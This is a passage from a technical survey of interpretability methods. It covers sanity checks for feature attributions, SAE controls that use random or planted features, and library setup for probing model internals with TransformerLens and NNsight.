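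- Edits that are largest where the model is most sensitive. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a slope of 1 on one prompt, and is 0 on both counts on another. Removing it lowers the score by 4 and by 0, an average of 2. Multiplying the average activation of 2 by the average slope of 0.5 gives only 1. Steering avoids this error because it makes the same edit on every prompt.

### How large the gap is in real models

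Guo and colleagues tested four language models, each with an SAE on one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure the features' effects. The score was the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations for each task.

The gradient estimate was almost exactly right for small steering steps. For features chosen by their probe slope, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the real effect, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues also removed features one at a time and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones.

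| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a wrong sign, so the probe's 17 to 35 percent, though below chance, doesn't mean that its predictions usually pointed the wrong way. The probe predicted no change for many features because they were inactive at the last token, the only one it reads. They also tried probes that average over all tokens, which almost eliminated predictions of no change. Those probes still disagreed with the gradient estimate about the sign in 16 to 54 percent of cases, and they still overstated the effects.

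For example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked the features for this task with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that allows for correlated features. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this was a much smaller edit to the activations. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the features chosen by the gradient to have done better than those chosen by FDFI. It was the only case that qualified, so it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect but does not show how common it is.

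A broader comparison covered 28 model-task pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether a ranking of the features FDFI had selected put the one with the largest steering effect first.

| Ranked by | Steering by one standard deviation | By the feature's maximum activation | By five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
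| Random order (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The gradient's lead shrinks as the steps get larger, as expected of a first-order estimate. The first column also makes the gradient look somewhat better than it is, because the gradient and the steering effect came from the same prompts.

A fairer test used some prompts to choose up to ten features for each task and other prompts to measure the effect of removing them. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 cases. Their effects were also larger than those of sets chosen by the difference between class averages in 24 cases, and of FDFI's sets in 23. The difference from FDFI was not statistically reliable, and on Gemma-2-2B FDFI's sets had the larger effect on average. A good measure based on recordings can still find features that matter, even though it can't predict what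 changing them will do. Guo and colleagues recommend using such measures to find candidates, and using interventions or gradients to support claims about effects.

### Reproducible rankings that fail

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that judging methods by the stability of their rankings can favour some of the worst ones. A ranking is stable if the method puts the units in nearly the same order on two samples of data. Someone without time to test a ranking may check its stability instead, because a method with stable rankings seems to be measuring something real.

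They ranked rows of weights in five language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Each row produces one number in the output of an attention or MLP layer, so setting its weights to zero silences that number on every input. They compared seven ways to rank the rows:

- in random order
- by the average size of the weights
- by Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs
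- by the average size of the row's output (mean activation)
- by integrated gradients
- by LRP, in its version for transformers
- by a consensus that combines the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients.

The test has two halves. Removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm, and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. Eswar and colleagues measured harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their summary measure is the difference between the two results:

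validity gap = perplexity without the top rows − perplexity without the bottom rows

A random ranking should have a gap near zero, because its top and bottom rows are both random samples.

To measure stability, they ranked the rows using 8 text samples and again using 128, and correlated the two rankings. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 percent of the rows removed:

| Ranked by | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity without the bottom rows | Perplexity without the top rows |
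|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |

The two most stable rankings, mean activation and Wanda, did not identify rows that the model could do without. Removing the rows that either one ranked as least important made LLaMA-3.1-8B perform worse than a model that gives every token the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of the vocabulary. Eswar and colleagues found the same mismatch between stability and validity in Qwen3-8B.

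Stability measures only whether a method ranks rows the same way on different samples. Sorting the rows alphabetically would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show which rows matter. Ranking them by the average size of their weights is similar, since it uses no text and so can't change from one sample to another. A row's usual output size may also depend little on the text, which would explain why eight samples are enough to estimate it, but a large output isn't necessarily important. Instability isn't a good sign either, as integrated gradients was more stable than LRP, and the rows integrated gradients ranked lowest were much safer to remove. A low correlation may only mean that the method needs more data.

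The validity gap is less informative than the two perplexities it is calculated from. The gap is largest for LRP, but only because removing LRP's top rows gave a perplexity of 8 million instead of 1 million, and the model no longer works in either case. The perplexity after removing the bottom rows is more useful for deciding what to remove, and integrated gradients and the consensus did far better on it than the other rankings. Even so, neither left the model working well. After the consensus's bottom rows were removed, the model's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and completion tasks was 0.39, compared with about 0.28, which is close to guessing, for the rankings that did not use attribution.

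A method may also look good because it takes its rows from the right layers. Eswar and colleagues checked this by removing as many rows from each layer as the method did, but choosing them at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, random rows raised perplexity to 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows integrated gradients chose, so its choice within each layer clearly mattered. With LRP's layer counts, random rows gave 459, better than the 830 from LRP's own rows. In this test, LRP was better at choosing layers than at choosing harmless rows within them.

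Removing only the rows that both methods placed in the bottom 30 percent gave a perplexity of 10.7, the best result for this model. This removes fewer rows than either method alone, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

Zeroing nearly a third of a model's rows also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Eswar and colleagues argue that this disruption is common to both halves of the test and cancels out in the gap. It may not cancel completely, because zeroing a row with a large output disturbs the later layers more than zeroing one already close to zero. Like other zero ablations, the test also counts steady output, of the kind Yavuz found in the capital-city experiment, toward a row's importance. It is therefore more useful for deleting rows than for explaining why a model chose one answer over another.

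## Tests against known answers and random controls

A tool that ranks units will rank them even in a network that has learned nothing, and the top of a long list often looks meaningful. Suppose 10,000 units have nothing to do with zebras and vary independently of one another. An analyst records their activations on 100 pictures, half of them of zebras, and correlates each unit's activation with the label. Most of the correlations fall between −0.1 and 0.1, but the highest will usually be about 0.37. More than half of the pictures that activate that unit most will show zebras, so the analyst could easily mistake it for a zebra detector.

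In a 2009 neuroscience study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks and recommends running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism being studied, to see whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

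### Saliency maps from random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel mattered to a score. They used two tests:

- Replace the network's weights with random values, starting at the top layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after.
- Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

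"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) compared each method's maps for a trained network with its maps for a network with random weights, and separately with its maps for a network trained on random labels. A method that gives nearly the same map for the trained network and a randomized one cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

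Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, and their absolute values still correlated with those of the original maps. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, every background pixel is zero, so its attribution is zero whatever the weights are.

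Gradient times activation gives every inactive hidden unit a score of zero, whatever the layers above it do. An analyst who ranks units by the absolute size of their contributions may therefore get similar lists from a trained network and from one whose upper half is random. Keeping the signs makes the difference between the two networks easier to see.

### Criticism of the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that attributions should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. They first noticed that this test gave different results from another, in which they covered parts of a picture with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation did badly under randomization, but in the covering test it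 and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The covering test's results depend on what replaces the covered parts, but such a large disagreement still needed explaining.

One cause is noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would have a covariance of about zero, so its maps would seem to change almost completely and it would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep ReLU networks, which helps them in this test.

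The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to part of a picture, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful method should mark that part as irrelevant both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that LRP still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still marked a lake and some grass as irrelevant. Channels with large activations also tend to contribute strongly even when the layers above them are random. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried activations past the randomized layer, and the class logits before and after randomization were clearly correlated. The network had not changed completely, so a correct explanation should not have changed completely either.

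The choice of task also affects the test results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, producing maps that highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph may have only one prominent object, so maps from trained and random networks can both highlight it.

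The test is useful for rejecting methods whose output ignores the weights. However, passing it does not mean an attribution is correct, and a higher score does not mean one method is better than another.

Quantus, an open-source library that Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, runs the randomization test for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, along with measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It also includes two revised versions of the test. One averages attributions over slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise, and the other compares the complexity of attributions from the trained network with that of attributions from a fully random one. Quantus mainly evaluates attributions to inputs, but someone ranking hidden units can adapt the test by randomizing only the layers above them and correlating the units' signed contributions before and after. Leaving out units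 that are inactive on the input helps, since their contributions are zero both times.

### A p-value against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test that works for any method:

1. Run the method on the trained network and compute a number that measures success, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B random versions of the network with the same architecture.
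3. Run the same method on each version and compute the same number.
4. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random versions does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 versions, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or 0.0099. Tests of many layers or units still need a correction for the number of tests.

The paper applies the test to BERT with 100 random versions. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing at deciding whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. Hewitt and Liang's control task guards against a similar mistake by giving the probe arbitrary labels instead of randomizing the network.

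For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random versions. The other layers may well contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and is still there after they pass through a random network.

A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how the language model Pythia-160M represents their names. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the blocks above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38 percent after the random blocks and rose slightly after the trained ones. If the last layer had been compared only with guessing, the blocks would have appeared to supply information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

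The choice of random network determines what the test can show. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing one block tests only what that block adds. The appropriate control for a claim about individual neurons is a random rotation of the layer's activations, which Bau and colleagues used in their work on labelled channels.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

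In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions at the start of training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also ran the trained models on noise, giving every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

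For each feature's score, a language model described what activated the feature, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in texts activated it. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

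This is likely because a random transformer still gives a token similar activations each time it occurs. An SAE can learn a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activations over different tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

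So the features did differ, but the standard score did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues stress that their result does not mean SAEs find nothing in trained models. For someone ranking features, it means that a list of clearly described features is no evidence that the network learned them. They tested only language models, but features for a plain colour or texture in an image model would deserve the same suspicion.

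### Networks with a planted circuit

Random controls do not show whether another explanation would fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, each of which copies the input and can turn on the output by itself. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both reproduce the output perfectly, and they are the same size, so a preference for the smallest circuit gives no reason to choose one over the other.

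Forcing each unit on separately while the input is off, much as Mueller recommends for redundant units, shows which circuit is correct. The output turns on both times, and only the circuit with both units predicts this.

The right answer is easy to read off in a very small network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built *InterpBench* (2024) to provide known answers for transformers that look more like ordinary ones. They start with a known program and assign each of its variables to a component of the transformer. During training, they copy a component's activation from one input into the network's run on another, and train it to give the output the program would give after the same swap. They also swap components that have no part in the program and penalize any change in the output. The resulting network has a known circuit, and its weights come from training. One of the planted circuits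 performs the indirect object identification task.

A search method that misses part of a planted circuit is definitely wrong. But these networks were trained to keep each variable in its assigned place, and ordinary networks may spread their calculations out more. Because the training used swaps between inputs, the planted circuit is the right answer for resample ablation but not necessarily for zero ablation.

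Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared methods more broadly in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, including one from InterpBench. The first of its two parts covers circuits. Nobody knows the true circuit in ordinary models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, which prevents a method from looking good because of one favourable size. The best results came from attribution methods such as EAP-IG and from methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to switch off.

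The second part tests whether a method can find where a layer's activations hold a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The test copies that part of the activations from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as it should. DAS, which trains directions to find the variable, did best. It has an advantage over SAEs because it learns from examples of the variable, while an SAE learns its features without information about the task. That advantage does not explain why SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which involve no learned directions.

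### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known feature directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, with varying strengths. The SAEs had the correct number of features, and their training targeted the correct number of active ones.

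In the simpler setting, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types of SAE, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A direction counted as found if one of the SAE's features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

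The more realistic setting had a few common features and many rare ones. The most common appeared in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features. The other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

An SAE can score high despite such poor recovery because some features occur much more often than others. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nine features in ten. If the decisive evidence for a class is rare, the SAE may have no feature for it, and that evidence will then be missing from any ranking of the SAE's features.

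The planted features were independent, whereas real ones often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also tried an artificial dataset with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the directions best. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Success on artificial data is still only indirect evidence about real activations, which may not be sums of separate features.

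### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used random controls instead. They trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
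- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If the usual measures reward finding real features, normal SAEs should clearly beat all three. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, best feature | Probe accuracy, best five | Editing score |
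|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes predicted concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Korznikov and colleagues also scored how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a description. A partly random SAE scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. They conclude that high scores on these measures do not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance.

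The summary that random SAEs nearly match trained ones combines the best results from two different random versions. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, but did not come close on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs, but did worse on probing. Over three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing.

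The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak control because it can learn a lot. A direction required to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start. Two unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, so it is not surprising that the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

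The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others stay the same, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of success on these two parts. An edit that did nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed almost completely at the second, so it would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about 0.05 above that baseline, compared with about 0.22 for the trained SAE, which scored 0.72. In the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Hardly any edit worked in those layers, so the small gaps there are weak evidence about random features.

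The experiment is still a good reason not to accept a score without a control. The frozen decoder's probing result is the most informative because its directions are random. Its encoder learned when to activate them, which may be enough for a feature to track a concept. So a feature's success as a detector does not validate its direction, which is what an analyst subtracts when removing the feature.

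TopK led on planted features, but no similar gap appeared on real activations, where frozen versions of TopK were also competitive. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the lead to the artificial setup. The missing gap could equally be due to weak measures, since none of them can count how many true features an SAE trained on real activations has found.

For image models, the researchers compared released SAEs for CLIP with SAEs with entirely random weights. They informally inspected pictures that activated each feature to different degrees, without scoring them, and concentrated on rarely active features. In layers 3 and 9, some of the trained features represented a clearer concept than the random ones. In layers 5 and 7, many of the trained features were ambiguous.

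### Training again from another seed

A feature may be specific to one training run of the SAE, because the result depends on the random seed that sets the SAE's initial weights and the order of its data. Analysts who remove a feature usually assume that it belongs to the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this assumption on two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of model, layer and SAE size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same images.

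The test has four steps:

1. Pair each feature in one SAE with a different feature in another, choosing the pairs so that their directions agree as closely as possible overall.
2. Remove the first feature and record the change in the model's output on 500 new images.
3. Remove its partner instead and record that change.
4. Divide the squared difference between the two changes by the squared size of the first.

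A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the partner's effect points in the same direction but is half as large, the error is exactly 0.25, so the pair barely passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that pass | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) |
| Pairs with a random-direction SAE | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 |
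| Shuffled pairs | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs | 50 of 640 (8%) | 211 of 640 (33%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

The choice of 0.25 as the limit does not affect the order. With limits of 0.1 and 0.5, the share is 7.5 and 16.3 percent for layer 6 of DINOv2, and 61 and 75 percent for layer 11.

A formula for the same error at the layer where the feature is removed shows why similar directions are not enough:

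error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activations agree across image patches, and r is the strength of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.71 = 0.29, so two features that look almost identical fail. Li confirmed this with altered copies of the SAEs that kept every direction but swapped what activated them, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

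The formula also shows that the random directions were a weak control, because they were practically certain to fail. The error is at least 1 − c²ρ² whatever the value of r, so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. In a layer with 768 dimensions, even the closest of 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. The shuffled pairs, which Li added after seeing the main results, were also unlikely to pass. These controls show that the test does not pass everything, but the share of real matches that fail is more informative, particularly the 88 percent in layer 6.

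The formula also gives a quick check, because it doesn't require running the later layers. Li predicted that a pair would pass if its error at the edited layer was at most 0.25, and this prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In DINOv2's layer 6, the check added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. It can still miss a real difference. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

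The SAEs learned from only 4,000 images. For DINOv2 that is about a million patches and summary positions, each used about 80 times during training. A larger and more varied training set might well produce more consistent features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this from language models in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. Two features matched if their encoder weights and their directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

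| Tokens | BatchTopK features with a match | ReLU features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the largest SAE, so it doesn't show that the features are still changing. Looser matches can be meaningless. In one, the small SAE's feature responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while the large SAE's feature responded to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed, so their percentages do not estimate how many features SAEs trained with different seeds would share. But their results suggest that some of the disagreement Li found could come from the small training set.

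Even a feature that appears with every seed may be irrelevant to a given decision. Li measured changes in the model's whole output, which for DINOv2 is a set of activations without class labels. A feature could alter that output in the same way in all five SAEs yet have no effect on the zebra score of a classifier built on top. The stable rankings that Eswar and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Repeated training can reveal that a feature depends on chance, but the analyst still has to measure the feature's effect on the score.

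### Software for SAE controls

No single library runs all of these tests. SAEBench calculates most of the measures that Korznikov et al. and Ghosh et al. used, including probing, editing and automatic descriptions. Its editing test supports only Gemma models. Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, generates and scores descriptions of features, and Heap et al. based their scoring on it. An analyst can run either library on a trained SAE and on a random control, but has to supply the control.

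Korznikov and colleagues trained their frozen versions with dictionary_learning. Each version took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so including all three adds about a day and a half of computing to an experiment. The researchers recommend using the same data and settings as for the main SAE, repeating the training with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Someone who starts from a released SAE can begin with controls that do not require training another one, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the layer's activations.

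## Applying the tools to a new model and dataset

An analyst who has a trained model and some labelled data can produce a tested list of units in seven steps. As an example, an imaginary hotel company uses GPT-2 small to sort guests' comments. It adds the start of a verdict to each comment, as in "The staff were helpful. Overall, the stay was", and counts the comment as praise if " good" gets a higher logit than " bad" as the next token. The company wants to know which MLP neurons drive that choice. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. All the company's results below are invented for illustration.

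### 1. Get access to the internals

Some libraries rewrite a model in their own code, with hooks built in. Others attach hooks to the original code.

TransformerLens's developers used to rewrite every supported architecture as one shared transformer, so analysis code for one model worked on all of them. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. An object called TransformerBridge wraps that code, and an adapter for each architecture gives its parts common names. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures at release, compared with about two dozen model families for version 2.0.

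```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
prompt = "The staff were helpful. Overall, the stay was"

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
print(cache["blocks.6.mlp.hook_out"].shape)
```

Hook names now end in `hook_in` or `hook_out` wherever possible. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream entering the first layer, is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still work as aliases, but the documentation is inconsistent about whether they need a special mode, so the new names are safer for new code.

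Users can easily pick the wrong hook. The last line of the code above reads the 768 numbers that layer 6 (counting from 0) adds to the residual stream, not the activations of its 3,072 neurons. Users can catch this mistake by printing the shape and comparing it with the expected shape for that hook, listed in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*. Seth and colleagues explain that CircuitKIT's neuron-level search also scores the residual-stream numbers by default, so the user has to select `post_act` to score the hidden neurons.

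Version 3.0 also stopped changing the weights on loading, so an old analysis can give different numbers on the same model. Three of the changes that older versions made by default show why:

- Layer normalization standardizes the activations, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. Older versions moved the scale and constant into the next layer's weights. If the scale is 2 and the next weight is 3, they become 1 and 6. The next layer computes the same result, but the activation recorded between them is half as large.
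- Older versions centred the logits on zero. If two tokens have logits of 5 and 2 and the average over the vocabulary is 1, they become 4 and 1. The difference is still 3, but an analysis of a single logit changes.
- Attention heads in some models add a constant to their output. Older versions moved it into a bias that the whole layer shares, so zeroing a head left the constant in place. With the original weights, zeroing the head removes the constant too, and the drop in the score can be different. Mean ablation gives the same result either way, because the head's average includes the constant.

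None of the three affects the hotel company's analysis beyond rounding, because it uses MLP neurons and a difference between two logits. Someone who needs the old numbers can call `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, analyses that divide a logit among the model's components need this mode, while comparisons with the Hugging Face model need the original weights. The call changes the weights permanently, so undoing it requires reloading the model. Calling it twice repeats part of the processing.

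NNsight is a more general choice because it wraps any PyTorch model, including an image classifier. This code removes one channel from a ResNet-50:

```python
from nnsight import NNsight
from torchvision.models import resnet50

model = NNsight(resnet50(weights="DEFAULT").eval())

with model.trace(images):
    model.layer4.output[:, 12] = 0    # channel 12, at every position
    logits = model.output.save()
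```

The lines inside the `with` block describe what to do when the network reaches each layer, and `save()` keeps a value for later use. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which setting three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

For models too large to run locally, adding `remote=True` to a trace sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared hardware. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, remote patching was faster than local patching for models with 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the service as free with a registered key and lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among its models. Researchers may need to check their eligibility before planning a project around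 NDIF, because lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, a guide to another library that uses the service, reports that only users in the United States have access.

Speed is not a good reason to prefer one library for local work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched a batch of 32 sentences on Llama-3.1-8B with four libraries, and each took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model and NNsight took 6, but this was before TransformerLens 3.0, when the library still converted the weights.

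In pyvene, the user names a component and a type of intervention in a configuration, and the library builds the modified model. It can also wrap an NNsight model, although pyvene's *NDIF Integration* lists remote runs as under construction. Prisma offers ready-made hooks for vision transformers, and SAELens loads sparse autoencoders for analysts who want to rank learned features instead of neurons.

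### 2. Check that the outputs match

A wrapper can contain mistakes, so the next step is to give the wrapped and original models the same input and compare their logits.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2")
tokens = bridge.to_tokens(prompt)
with torch.no_grad():
    gap = (bridge(tokens) - original(tokens).logits).abs().max()
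```

Both models must receive the same token IDs. Tokenizing the text separately for each can create a false mismatch, because one tokenizer may add a start-of-text token that the other leaves out. The code takes the largest difference because an average can hide a serious error on a few tokens.

Intermediate activations can also be wrong. According to the commit log of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*), the library read a setting for how some models encode token positions but never applied it. In models that used the setting, the library's reconstruction of the attention calculation was off by about 0.005.

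An update to the original code can also break an analysis without an error message. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how, in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, layers in Llama and Qwen models stopped returning their activations inside a tuple (a kind of list) and began returning them directly. Older analysis code took element 0 to unpack the tuple. After the change, element 0 would be the first prompt in the batch, so an edit meant for every prompt could affect only one.

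Dumas's library, nnterp, adds uniform names to NNsight. When it loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shapes, attention weights add up to 1 and interventions affect the output. These checks caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. As of November 2025, nnterp did not yet give uniform access to MLP neuron activations, so someone ranking the neurons still needed NNsight's own names.

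Two quick tests work with any library. Replacing a unit's activation with its own value should leave the score unchanged. Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, with its values from another prompt of the same length should give exactly the other prompt's score. If either test fails, the hook is in the wrong place or the edit doesn't take effect.

Mixture-of-experts models need a larger numerical tolerance. Each layer has several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3000, a rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token through different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that when Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, ran in half precision, the absolute errors in its logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests leaving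 the weights unprocessed and using a more precise number format.

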